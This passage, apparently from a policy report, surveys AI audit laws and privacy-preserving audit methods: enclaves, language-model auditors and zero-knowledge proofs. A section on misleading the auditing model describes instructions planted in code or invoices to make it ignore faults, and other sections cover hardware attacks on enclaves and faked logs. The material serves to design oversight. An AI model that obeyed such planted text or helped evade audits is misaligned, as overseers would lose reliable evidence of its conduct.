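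The auditor's report must state whether the developer has substantially complied, describe any material deviations and explain the methods used. Within 30 days of receiving it, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. The developer may remove whatever is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full report while the model is in use and for five years afterward.

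The law firm DLA Piper (2026) points out that no state body has an explicit right to see the unredacted report. The act exempts unredacted reports in the state's possession from freedom-of-information requests, so its drafters apparently expected the state to obtain some of them. But unless the developer shares the report or the attorney general obtains it through other legal powers, nobody outside the company and its auditor can check whether the redactions were justified. Brundage and colleagues would give an oversight body the full report at AAL-3 and above.

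A second weakness is the standard the auditor applies. The act requires each developer to write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework has to cover ten subjects, such as thresholds for dangerous abilities and the security of model weights, but the developer sets the thresholds. A company could therefore pass its audit by following a lax framework. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, with penalties of up to $1 million that can rise to $3 million, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). For a company just above the act's revenue threshold, $3 million is about 0.6% of annual revenue.

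### California's rules for auditors and Virginia's study

California enacted two laws on 9 September 2026. The first, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets the state recognise private auditors with expertise in AI risk as independent verification organisations (IVOs), but does not require any company to hire one. By 1 January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must publish criteria for recognising IVOs and procedures for suspending them. The agency must consider conflicts of interest and technical skill, and security lapses can count towards suspension. If someone later sues over harm from an AI system, the court may treat an audit under one of the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

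The second law sets up a public registry of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may sell or carry out audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). They may not audit their own work, or assign anyone who held a relevant job at the company in the previous 12 months. Each report must list its limitations, including any important gaps in access, which helps prevent a narrow audit from passing for a broad one. But the auditor gives the report to the audited company, and the law does not require anyone to publish it.

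Lawmakers weakened the bill in two ways before passing it. Earlier drafts barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, but the final law bars this only during the audit. The final law also drops the drafts' restrictions on disclosing confidential information, so companies will have to secure confidentiality by contract.

Virginia has only commissioned a study. The Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), or HB 797, directed a legislative commission to study whether a framework for IVOs is feasible and to report by 1 November 2026. The commission was to examine licensing only if it recommended such a framework. The bill passed 84–14 and its Senate counterpart passed 40–0, according to Fathom (2026), an organisation that promotes IVOs and sponsored California's SB 813. These votes show wide support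 for studying the idea, but they are weaker evidence of support for binding rules, which would impose costs that a study does not.

| | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 | Virginia HB 797 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main requirement | Annual audits of large developers | State criteria for recognising IVOs | Registration of auditors | A study |
| Date | From 1 January 2028 | By 1 January 2028 | From 1 January 2029 | Report due 1 November 2026 |
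| Must a company hire an auditor? | Yes | No | No | No |
| Right of access for the auditor | "Materials reasonably necessary" | None | None, but the auditor must report gaps | None |
| Who receives the audit report | The public and the state, with redactions | Not specified | The company | Not applicable |

### Federal proposals

None of these states yet combines compulsory audits with a public test of auditors' competence. Federal law could do so, but the proposals differ widely. *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right*, published in September 2026 by the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights advocacy group, describes the range of proposals. Some would require audits only for certain uses of AI. Others would certify models through IVOs, create a single testing body, have a government agency approve systems before release, or place outside assessors within AI companies.

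In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of Anthropic's preferred bill, which the company had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that the bill would not require evaluators to have a licence and would override some state laws, although Anthropic promised to reword the part about state laws. Without a licence requirement, small research groups could start work at once, but customers would have to judge the quality of evaluators themselves. Audit executives criticised the same gap in the White House accord.

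### Too few auditors, too many rules

The shortage of qualified auditors is the most practical objection to all these plans. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, raised a version of this objection in a letter on AB 1405. The group noted that the auditing industry was still developing and that audits were costly.

Brundage and colleagues accept that the profession has to grow quickly without lowering its standards. They suggest that a lead auditor could hire specialists in subjects such as biosecurity, and that an accreditation scheme could certify people at several levels of skill. The Illinois requirement also starts late, which gives firms time to train staff, and the revenue threshold limits demand. California may also gain auditors from its accountants, who can satisfy the registry's rules on independence and competence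 by following their own professional standards. However, relying on accountants would increase the number of auditors faster than the number who understand how AI agents work.

Cost is a weaker objection for the largest developers than for smaller ones. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with great uncertainty, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. The higher levels could cost several million dollars a year. For a company large enough to be covered by the Illinois law, a $1 million audit would cost at most 0.2% of annual revenue. But if the procurement agent's developer earned $5 million a year, even an AAL-1 audit would cost 6% to 12% of its revenue, so small companies would need something much cheaper.

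Companies that operate across the country may also face conflicting state rules. Under the 2026 laws, Illinois allows a developer to stop its auditor from keeping or copying documents, while California will require registered auditors to keep the evidence behind their results for ten years. A developer that wanted one audit to serve in both states might have to give up the Illinois protection. It could do so without violating Illinois law, which permits the restriction but doesn't require it.

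Lawmakers have tried to limit such problems. Under SB 813, California's agency must accept audits prepared for similar requirements where practicable. Illinois will let a developer comply by following a federal rule if it is at least substantially equivalent and includes independent audits. This option does not cover other states' rules, so a single national standard would be simpler for companies, though whether it would be better for the public depends on what it required.

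### What the audits would have to cover

The Center for Democracy and Technology supports outside assessment in principle but doubts that every version would help. It warns that a badly designed system could overlook the most important causes of risk, neglect the harms that affect people most, or protect AI companies more than the public. The group cites a 2021 New York City law that requires audits of AI hiring tools but appears to have been too narrow to change employers' behaviour much.

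The Illinois law is open to a similar criticism. It defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. An audit under the act would probably never consider whether a procurement agent leaks suppliers' prices or favours its developer's partners. Lawmakers can reasonably begin with the worst dangers, especially while auditors are scarce. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine four broader kinds of risk, which include theft of users' data, an agent's unintended behaviour, deliberate misuse, and social harms such as emotional dependence on AI.

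Even a broad audit with full access needs tests that measure the right thing. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) observes that reliable evaluations are still very hard to build, that assessors struggle to predict how people will use a system, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. Deep access does not solve these problems, but they affect some claims less than others. An auditor with the right records can establish whether the procurement agent's developer ran the tests it reported, and whether anyone overruled a warning before release. It is harder to predict how the agent will treat an unfamiliar invoice, no matter how many documents the auditor has read.

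## The case for audits run inside protected hardware

Reading rooms and contracts still depend on the auditor to keep the developer's documents secret and on the developer to honour its promise to protect the auditor's tests. Protected hardware can partly replace this trust. A trusted execution environment (TEE), or enclave, is a part of a processor that the hardware isolates from the rest of the machine. It keeps its memory encrypted, so the computer's owner cannot read the contents or change them unnoticed. If the developer loads its model into an enclave and the auditor loads its tests, the machine can run the tests and release only what both sides agreed to beforehand. This would give them the mutual privacy that Bucknall and colleagues call for.

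### How remote attestation works

Remote attestation gives an outsider evidence that an enclave is genuine and runs the expected program before the outsider sends it a secret. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a hash of the software inside. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters even one character of the software. The processor signs the hash with a secret key, and the chip's maker vouches for that key with a certificate.

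In *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, Bicakci (2026) lists three checks for the recipient of the signed report. The signature must trace back to the chip's maker. The hash must match a program the recipient has approved. The report must also contain a random number the recipient has just sent, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

Suppose the procurement agent's developer and an auditor want to know how often the agent exceeds its spending limit on 1,000 secret test invoices. They could proceed like this:

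1. They write a small program that feeds invoices to the agent and counts the payments above the limit. Both sides read the program and compute its hash.
2. A machine starts the program in an enclave, where it generates a public key and a matching private key. The private key never leaves the enclave.
3. The processor signs a report containing the program's hash and the public key. Developer and auditor each carry out the three checks.
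4. The developer uses the public key to encrypt the agent, and the auditor uses it to encrypt the invoices. Only the enclave can decrypt them.
5. The program runs the test and releases the count, together with a signed statement that ties the count to the hashes of the agent, the invoices and the program.
6. The enclave shuts down and erases both secrets.

For the audit to cover the agent and not just its model, the developer also has to load the harness, the system instructions and a simulated payment system.

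The signed statement proves only that this computation took place. Bicakci stresses that attestation does not certify a good decision. If the invoices are too easy, the enclave's count will be accurate but misleading about the agent. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on one manufacturer's enclaves, explains that the hardware protects the environment, not the program running inside it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that an outsider learns little from the hash of a program whose contents are secret. Both sides therefore have to read the testing program in step 1, even though the agent and the invoices stay hidden.

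### Linking the test result to the model in use

*Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth et al., 2025) extends this kind of exchange so that customers can benefit from it. Its design has three protocols, and the signed statements about the model and its test result go into a public log.

The optional prepare protocol helps with models too large for the enclave. The developer loads the full model, and the enclave makes a smaller version by quantising it (storing each weight less precisely). The enclave then signs a statement linking the hashes of the two versions. The developer can audit the small version and deploy the large one, presenting the audit as a valid approximation. This is the weakest part of the design, because the statement proves where the small model came from but not that the two behave alike. For example, a preference for certain suppliers might appear in only one of them.

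The audit protocol resembles the six steps above. The auditor's code runs in a sandbox inside the enclave, so neither the code nor the model can interfere with the rest of the process. The code produces a single overall result, and the enclave signs a statement binding that result to the hashes of the model, the code and the test data.

In the inference protocol, a customer uses the model through a new enclave, which first fetches the earlier statements from the log. The enclave shuts down if the developer loads a model whose hash does not match. Each answer comes with a signed record of the prompt, the response, the model and its audit result. The manufacturer could therefore confirm that the model reading its invoices was the one the auditor had tested, and that the developer had not substituted another. After a wrongful payment, it could take the record to a regulator.

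Schnabl and colleagues built a prototype on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, using ordinary processor cores. They ran Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model quantised to 4 bits per weight, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. These covered general knowledge, summarising news articles and responding to toxic messages. They then repeated the tests without an enclave, on similar cores and on a GPU, the kind of chip that normally runs AI models:

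| | Enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 4 cores | No enclave, 8 cores | No enclave, GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens (word fragments) per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 3.54 | 202 |
| Cost per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $3.01 | $0.12 |
| General knowledge questions answered correctly | 51.4% | 52.6% | 48.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic responses | 2.4% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 2.6% |

The enclave was about 110 times slower than the GPU and 48 times as expensive per token. Most of the difference came from not using a GPU. Running on four cores inside the enclave was only 10% slower than running on four cores outside it, though it cost about twice as much because the enclave needed a larger rented machine. The GPU also ran the model at 16-bit precision, which helps explain its better score on general knowledge.

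If the procurement agent used a model this small and wrote 500 tokens for each of the 1,000 test invoices, the audit would take about three days in the enclave and 41 minutes on the GPU. The enclave would cost only $29, so the main obstacles were speed and memory, and a larger model would make both worse.

### What protected GPUs can do now

Schnabl and colleagues expected that GPUs with built-in protection could cut the overhead to about five times, but the overhead measured in 2026 was much lower. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) compared protected and unprotected runs on a single H100, a widely used NVIDIA chip. Without protection, the machine produced 17.7% more text with a 7-billion-parameter model and 21.1% more with a 30-billion-parameter one.

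Newer chips do even better. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, tested a server with eight of NVIDIA's B200 chips. Protection reduced the speed of answering requests by 1–3% with well-configured software and by 30–40% with some standard set-ups. Training slowed by 10–13%. Asad and Grunseid work for a confidential-computing company, and they did not test whether the protection holds.

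The GPU's arithmetic runs at almost full speed in protected mode. The delay comes from encrypting data and instructions as they pass between chips. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction sent to the GPU took about 12 microseconds longer, and a model may need hundreds of instructions to produce one token. Serving software can avoid most of this delay by recording the sequence of instructions once and letting the GPU replay it. In a synthetic test, protection made each step take 2.41 times as long without a recording, but only 1.04 times as long with one.

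Auditors who look inside the model lose some of this advantage. In *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe a trial by Pour Demain, a Brussels think tank, on the enclave platform of their company, Tinfoil. Pour Demain examined the activations of GLM-5.1, a model of about 744 billion parameters, on eight protected H200 chips. The overhead was 33–38%, mainly because the inspection tool could not work with recorded instructions. An auditor can tolerate that, since an hour-long test would take about 80 minutes. The white-box access that Casper and colleagues consider necessary is therefore feasible in an enclave, even for a very large model.

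However, activations can also reveal trade secrets. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes a standard interface that would give evaluators useful signals from inside a model without revealing its raw parameters, and would limit how much information could leave the enclave.

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues thought that confidential evaluations would have to become significantly more efficient to be viable for frontier systems. The later results largely remove that objection for models that fit on one server, but Asad and Grunseid did not measure models spread across several servers, which they expect to be harder to protect efficiently.

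### Trials with companies and governments

The nonprofit OpenMined develops PySyft, open-source software that lets one organisation run approved computations on another's private data. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (Beers and Toner, 2025) describes two cases in which companies and outside researchers used it.

The first, in 2023, involved the French video platform Dailymotion and the Christchurch Call, a coalition formed to combat extremist content online after the 2019 Christchurch shootings. Dailymotion uploaded records of its recommendations to a secure server and gave the researchers mock data to develop their code on. After reviewing their proposal, Dailymotion let the code run on the real records. The researchers found that the algorithm did not disproportionately amplify highly suggestive videos. Because they never saw the real records,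 neither side needed an extensive legal review, but the researchers also had no confidential data of their own to protect.

In 2024, OpenMined ran a trial with Anthropic and the UK AI Safety Institute that aimed to protect both sides' secrets. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe a test in an H100 enclave that used public stand-ins for those secrets. GPT-2, an old and small language model, replaced Anthropic's model, and five rows of a public biology dataset replaced the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transferring the files, running the test and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Anthropic could read the evaluation code, and the researcher could see the model's architecture, so each side still learned things it might not in a real audit.

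Beers and Toner concluded in February 2025 that model owners could no longer use privacy, security and intellectual property as conclusive excuses for refusing access. That was premature, because a trial with GPT-2, whose weights were already public, could not show that a company would trust an enclave with weights it wanted to keep secret.

Better evidence came in August 2026, when Google DeepMind (2026) announced what it called the first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class model. The evaluation covered Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of the company's lighter commercial models. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) tested it with unpublished prompts from MLCommons, which produces AI benchmarks. Singapore's AI Safety Institute used its own prompts to look for harmful content in a Singaporean context. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind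 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, neither evaluator could see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the responses.

These trials show that a major developer will put a commercial model in an enclave with other people's secret tests. But they involved a model answering prompts, and an agent with tools and memory would be harder to reproduce in an enclave. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) also reports that the AVERI test ran on Google's own cloud, so the developer's side controlled the machine.

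### A language model as the auditor

A simple program can count overspends, but some audit questions require reading documents. An auditor may want to know whether the procurement agent's instructions favour certain suppliers, or whether a manager overruled a warning before release. In *Agentic Witnessing*, Rowstron (2026) proposes putting a language model in the enclave to read the developer's private files. The outside auditor sends questions to the model, which may reply only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error".

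Before the session, the developer signs a list with a hash of every file, so it cannot change a file midway. The developer also limits the number of questions and the number of file requests per question. As the model searches and opens files, the two sides keep a chain of hashes in which each entry depends on all the earlier ones, so neither can rewrite the record later without the other noticing. The outside auditor receives a signed answer to each question. The model's reasoning goes into a log that only the developer can decrypt.

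A dishonest auditor could use yes-or-no questions to extract a secret piece by piece, for example by asking whether the first bit of an encryption key is 1. A limit of 40 questions restricts how much the auditor can learn this way. An answer with four possible values carries at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, so 40 answers can release no more than 80 bits, which is too little to reveal a 256-bit key, let alone a model's weights. But four such sessions could release 320 bits, so the developer must also limit the total across sessions.

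Rowstron tested the system on 21 computer science papers and their accompanying code, treating the public code as private. Two of the five questions asked whether the code implemented the system in the paper and whether it produced the paper's results. With the correct papers, the system answered "yes" in 37 of 42 cases, and Rowstron inspected the five exceptions and found that they seemed justified. With randomly chosen wrong papers, it answered "no" all 42 times. In a separate test, it detected that a draft of Rowstron's own paper described limits on questions that the code did not yet implement.

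The system's judgements of quality were less stable. The other three questions asked whether the code was complete and tested, how polished it was, and whether its cryptography was correct. When Rowstron swapped in the wrong papers but kept the code the same, 18 of these 63 answers changed. A coding tool with full access to the files disagreed with 11 of the system's 105 answers to all five questions, and all 11 were about quality. The tool and the system both used Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, so they may have made the same mistakes, which the comparison could not reveal.

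For the procurement agent, this favours narrow questions, such as whether any line of the system instructions names a preferred supplier. A broad question about whether the agent treats suppliers fairly would probably get less reliable answers.

The experiment tested the model's reasoning more than the arrangement's privacy. Rowstron emulated the enclave and sent the files to Gemini over the internet, so a real developer would have needed to trust Google with them. Running a strong model on protected GPUs could remove that need.

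### A signed plan and a one-bit answer

A 2026 design called the "auditor in a box" turns this kind of questioning into a regular check. The two parties sign a plan that fixes the inputs, every processing step and the permitted outputs. A step can be ordinary code or an instruction to a named open-weight model. Ordinary code can also filter the final output, so even a tricked model cannot release more than the plan allows.

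Suppose the manufacturer and an auditor agree on a weekly check for leaks of supplier data. The manufacturer stores the procurement agent's encrypted logs, and only the enclave has the key. Each week, the enclave decrypts the new logs, and a model looks for one supplier's prices or bank details in messages to another. The enclave then releases a 1 if the model finds a leak and a 0 if it doesn't.

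The auditor receives 52 bits a year, enough for malicious code hidden in the plan to reveal one 15-digit number, such as a bank account number. An honest check reveals much less. If leaks occur in about one week a year, its answers carry only about 7 bits in total, because the auditor already expects nearly all of them to be 0. The enclave also has to answer at the same time every week, since a late or missing answer could be a signal too. Adding weekly checks for overspending and favouritism would raise the maximum to 156 bits a year.

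The model will sometimes be wrong. With a 1% chance of a false alarm each week, the chance of at least one in a year is about 41%. The design therefore includes an appeals process. The manufacturer can correct an error in the data or propose another question that would clear up the mistake, such as whether the two suppliers are branches of the same company. The enclave evaluates the appeal under signed instructions. A public ledger records all appeals, including failed ones, to discourage the manufacturer from trying one excuse after another until a real leak passes. Appeals do not help with leaks that the model misses, because the affected suppliers have no alarm to investigate.

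The weekly answer proves that the check ran on the logs the enclave received, but not that the enclave received all of them. The manufacturer could run a second copy of the agent for its most sensitive negotiations and keep that copy's logs out of the enclave, and the auditor would still receive 52 zeros. Logs can also be false before they reach the enclave, as with the faked tool calls that METR found at OpenAI.

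The proposed solution combines the enclave with visits from a human auditor who has broad access to the company's systems. The auditor decides which questions to ask, confirms that all the relevant logs reach the enclave, and returns regularly to check that nobody has changed the arrangement. The enclave can provide evidence between visits, but someone still needs the kind of access that Brundage and colleagues propose. A public prototype runs example plans in a real enclave, but it is not ready for confidential data because its visitors can sign in as either party.

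### Attacks on the hardware

Enclaves reduce the trust that developers and auditors need to place in each other, but both have to trust the chip's maker. According to *AMD SEV-SNP*, users of AMD's technology have to believe that the company has not built a back door into the chip, keeps its root keys safe, distributes genuine certificates and has no exploitable flaws in its security firmware. Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on different makers' hardware, so that people can rely on whichever maker they trust. This makes the result harder to fake but the secrets easier to steal, because a thief has to break into only one enclave.

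In 2025, two teams exposed serious weaknesses in protected hardware with TEE.fail and Battering RAM, attacks that use a device inserted between a computer's memory and its socket. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) traces both attacks to the way current enclaves encrypt memory. The same data at the same address always produces the same encrypted text, and an attacker can exploit these repetitions. TEE.fail can expose the keys that sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker forge a report for a machine that offers no protection. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) puts the cost of such attacks at under $1,000 and notes that Intel and AMD explicitly exclude them from the threats their products defend against.

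A lasting fix requires new hardware, and Sakurai thinks waiting for it is unrealistic. Some attacks don't require physical access. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a software-only attack that extracted a root secret from one generation of AMD server chips.

Sakurai addresses the physical attacks by verifying who controls the machine. The organisation that runs the data centre signs a certificate for each processor's unique identifier, and anyone checking an attestation report can confirm that it matches the certificate. The extra check takes about five milliseconds. The check is reliable only if the organisation protects its machines and does not attack them itself. This is hard to assume in an audit, because a developer that hosts the enclave might try to read the tests, and an auditor that hosts it might try to steal the model. In the AVERI trial, the evaluators had to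 trust Google not to attack hardware in its own data centres. A neutral host would avoid this conflict of interest, but both sides would have to trust another company.

Enclaves can also leak information through side channels, such as how long a computation takes. Rowstron suggests releasing every answer after the same delay, perhaps 20 minutes. Trask and colleagues warn that in large clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs could also reveal something about the model.

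ANSSI, the French cybersecurity agency, concludes that confidential computing cannot secure an entire system on its own. It can still improve on current audits, in which a developer may be able to read the auditor's prompts in its own server logs. To read them from an enclave, the developer would have to mount a deliberate attack that requires skill and perhaps special equipment. This is a substantial obstacle for a company that only wants a better test score, but it is less reassuring for a developer worried that a government might steal its most valuable weights.

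### Misleading the auditing model

A language model that reads private files may follow instructions hidden in them. For example, a developer could add a comment to its code telling the auditing model to ignore faults. Rowstron accepts that the system cannot keep such text out, because the model has to read the files to judge them. The system relies on deterrence instead. The developer has to plant the text before the session begins, and the signed record shows which files the model opened. The outside auditor can also ask whether the files contain hidden instructions. But only the developer can decrypt the full log, so the evidence may stay hidden unless a court or a contract forces the developer to disclose it.

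The auditing model can be misled even when the developer is honest. A supplier might hide an instruction in an invoice to manipulate the procurement agent. When the auditing model later read the invoice in the logs, the same instruction might manipulate that model too.

Bicakci recommends removing invisible text, flagging phrases that look like commands and recording what the screening found. The auditor-in-a-box design adds two defences. The plan can name several models and have the enclave choose one at random, because an attacker can practise on a copy of an open-weight model. Each side can also add its own secret filter to detect suspicious input. These measures make an attack harder but cannot rule it out. A one-bit output limits how much a deceived model can leak, but its answer may still be wrong.

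### Agreeing on what to run

Preparing and approving the computation took nearly all of the time in the 2024 trial with GPT-2. A plan for the procurement agent would take much longer. The parties would have to define what counts as a leak, choose a model to read the logs, decide who receives the result and agree on what happens after an alarm. They would also have to understand how the plan might work on data they could not see.

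A developer that reads the auditor's code to approve the plan may learn how the test works, even if it never sees the test data. Beers and Toner reported that OpenMined was working on ways to keep the code private too. But the developer would then have to let a program it could not inspect run on its most valuable model, and rely on the enclave's output limits to prevent theft.

The developer can also refuse the plan. In the OpenMined deployments that Beers and Toner studied, the model's owner could approve or reject every research question. An enclave can prevent the procurement agent's developer from altering the result of a test for favouritism, but it cannot make the developer agree to the test. Beers and Toner therefore suggest legislation requiring companies to cooperate with important research, even when they would prefer to decline.

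## The case for cryptographic proofs in place of access

An enclave protects the data inside it only while nobody breaks the chip, and both sides have to trust the chip's maker. A zero-knowledge proof removes that dependence. The developer runs the computation on its own machines and sends the auditor a file that anyone can use to confirm the result. The model never leaves the developer, so a careless auditor cannot leak it. A regulator could check the same file months later without the developer's help.

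### How to prove something about a hidden model

Suppose the procurement agent's developer wants to show that the agent's model approved no payment above the spending limit on 1,000 test invoices. The developer first hashes the model's weights together with a secret random number and publishes the result, called a commitment, so that it cannot swap in a different model later. The random number prevents outsiders from checking guesses about the weights. The auditor sends the invoices only after the commitment is published, so the developer cannot adjust the model to suit them.

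Next, the developer translates the model into a form that a proof system can handle. Proof systems add and multiply whole numbers, so the developer has to round the model's decimals. *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues, 2025) writes the translated computation as C(x, w) = y, where x is the invoices, w is the secret weights and y is the model's decisions. Some steps, such as replacing every negative number with zero, are neither additions nor multiplications. For these, the system uses a table of permitted inputs and outputs, and the developer proves that each step matches a row.

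The whole numbers wrap around, like the hours on a clock, when they reach a chosen prime number p. If p were 101, two payments of 60 and 50 would add up to 9 instead of 110, and so would appear to be under a limit of 100. Real systems use much larger primes, but the sums inside a language model are large too. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) describes a proof system whose prime is just under 2^31 and notes that one common sum can reach 2^30. The developer therefore also has to prove that every number stayed within its bounds.

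To generate the proof, the developer runs the translated model, records every intermediate value and encodes the record as polynomials. It commits to the polynomials and then must give their values at points it could not predict. An error anywhere in the record would produce a different polynomial, and two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. If d is one million and the points come from a set of about 2^124, the size Sable uses, a false record passes one such check with probability at most 10^6/2^124, or about 5 × 10^−32. The developer derives the points from a hash of its own commitments, so it can produce the proof alone. Zero-knowledge systems add random values so that the answers reveal nothing about the weights.

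The auditor then verifies the proof against the commitment, the invoices and the decisions. This usually takes seconds on an ordinary computer.

### What the proof leaves open

A valid proof shows that the developer knows weights that match the commitment, and that the stated computation, using those weights, produces these decisions from these invoices. Like an enclave's signed statement, it does not show that the invoices were a good test.

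A developer could also keep proving things about an approved model while customers use a different one, a problem Scaramuzza and colleagues call the deployment integrity gap. They suggest closing the gap with remote attestation or with a record that ties every answer to the commitment. The developer could instead attach a proof to every answer, but this would take much more computation.

A proof about the model does not cover the rest of the agent. The payment software might still duplicate a transfer that the model approved once. The developer could in principle translate that software too, but the large systems built so far prove only what the model computed.

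The privacy is also one-sided, because the developer has to run the invoices through the model and therefore sees all of them. The early commitment stops the developer from preparing for this audit, but the auditor will need new invoices for the next one.

### From small models to one with 400 billion parameters

Early schemes for proving audit results covered fairly small models. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) bundled proofs of a model's answers on a public dataset into a certificate of its accuracy or fairness. A buyer could then check a developer's benchmark score without seeing the weights. That year, Waiwitlikhit and colleagues extended proofs to training with ZkAudit, a system that supported an image classifier and a recommendation model. According to Scaramuzza and colleagues, a company could use ZkAudit to answer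 questions about copyright or censorship without revealing its weights or training data.

Scaramuzza and colleagues' own framework, first published in October 2025, organises such proofs into a repeatable audit. In their example, a lender has to show an auditor that its approved model produced a particular credit score. On a desktop workstation, a proof took 0.6 seconds for a model with 110 parameters and 0.7 seconds for a credit model with 7,800. These models normally produce an answer in a few millionths of a second, so proving it took about 100,000 times as long. Image classifiers with 0.4 to 3.5 million parameters all took about 7.8 seconds because the software padded them to the same size, so the results do not show how proving time would grow for larger models.

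Scaramuzza and colleagues compared these costs with published results for other methods. Running older image classifiers in enclaves took 1.05 to 2.13 times as long as running them unprotected. Multi-party computation, in which several organisations calculate together without pooling their data, took 30 seconds for one image classifier and required gigabytes of communication. They conclude that full proofs suit audits of a single decision on request, when the auditor does not want to trust a chip maker and may need to recheck the evidence later. This is reasonable for a disputed credit score, but an audit of the procurement agent would involve thousands of decisions by a far larger model.

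Until recently, proofs for large language models seemed impractical. A 2024 system called zkLLM took up to 15 minutes to prove one inference with a 13-billion-parameter model. In April 2026, Bicakci still considered proofs for models with tens of billions of parameters too computationally demanding to be practical. That November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced FlashProve, which lets a provider commit to a model and prove that the model produced a given response. Customers could use it to detect a routing service that substitutes a cheaper model, or an attacker who tampers with the text.

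Solberg, who built the competing Sable system, reports that FlashProve works on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model with 400.7 billion parameters. Each token uses only 16.15 billion of them. This appears to be the largest language model for which anyone had proved an inference by late 2026. The proving times below come from different hardware and cover different amounts of text, so they give only a rough comparison:

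| System | Model | Parameters | Time to prove | Size of proof | Hides the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scaramuzza and colleagues' framework | Credit model | 7,800 | 0.7 seconds | 21 KB | Yes |
| zkLLM | Llama-2-7B | 7 billion | 388 seconds | 183 KB | Yes |
| Sable | Qwen2.5-32B | 32 billion | 92.5 seconds for 4,096 tokens | 135 MB | Not fully |
| FlashProve | Llama 4 Maverick | 400.7 billion | About 9 seconds per 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 19 MB | Yes |

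Proofs are still slow to generate. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) reports that FlashProve needs 71 to 93 times as much time per GPU as an ordinary deployment takes to read the same text. At its rate of 111 tokens per second on one H100, proofs for 1,000 invoices of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours. A developer could do that for an occasional audit, but probably not for every answer to every customer.

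A standard FlashProve proof also checks only one token, the model's most likely next one. This would be enough for a model that answers "pay" or "hold" immediately. A model that first writes 500 tokens of reasoning would need either 500 proofs per invoice or FlashProve's optional check of a whole reply, which applies a looser standard. Sable proves every token of a reply, for 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request. But each proof reveals a little about the model's weights, and Solberg estimates that about 20,000 proofs would expose a closed model. Sable is therefore meant for models whose weights are already public.

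Both systems prove computations done by a whole-number copy of the model. The most likely next token differed between FlashProve's copy and the 16-bit model at 6.8% of positions in one set of text and 9.4% in another. For Sable's copy of Qwen2.5-32B, the figure was 13.7%. Different wording need not mean worse decisions, since Sable's copies of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and arithmetic. Still, a proof about the copy applies directly to the procurement agent only if the developer also deploys the copy. Song regards this mismatch as a more fundamental problem than the cost.

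Relying on mathematics instead of a chip still requires trust in the proof software. FlashProve uses Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, to prove that its protocol is sound and hides the weights. It tests the programs that carry out the protocol but does not prove them correct.

### Checking a random sample

It takes less computation to have the developer commit to everything it computes and then check only a random part. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes AFTUNE, a system that lets a customer check a provider this way when the provider fine-tunes and runs a model on its own servers.

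AFTUNE divides the model into blocks of consecutive layers. As the model answers a request, the provider saves the numbers that pass from one block to the next and sends their hashes to the customer. The customer can later pick a block to check. An enclave on the provider's side loads the block's weights and saved input, compares them with the hashes, recalculates the output and checks it against the saved one. The customer learns whether the block passed but never sees the weights. Since each block's output is the next block's input, the checks can link the customer's request to the final answer. For fine-tuning, AFTUNE also divides the work by training step and saves the weights and gradients at the boundaries.

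The provider must send the hashes before it learns which blocks the customer will choose. If k of N blocks are false and the customer checks n at random, the chance of missing every false block is C(N−k, n)/C(N, n), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. This is roughly (1 − k/N)^n. In the researchers' example, a provider falsifies 100 of 1,000 blocks and the customer checks 10, so the customer has a 65% chance of finding at least one false block.

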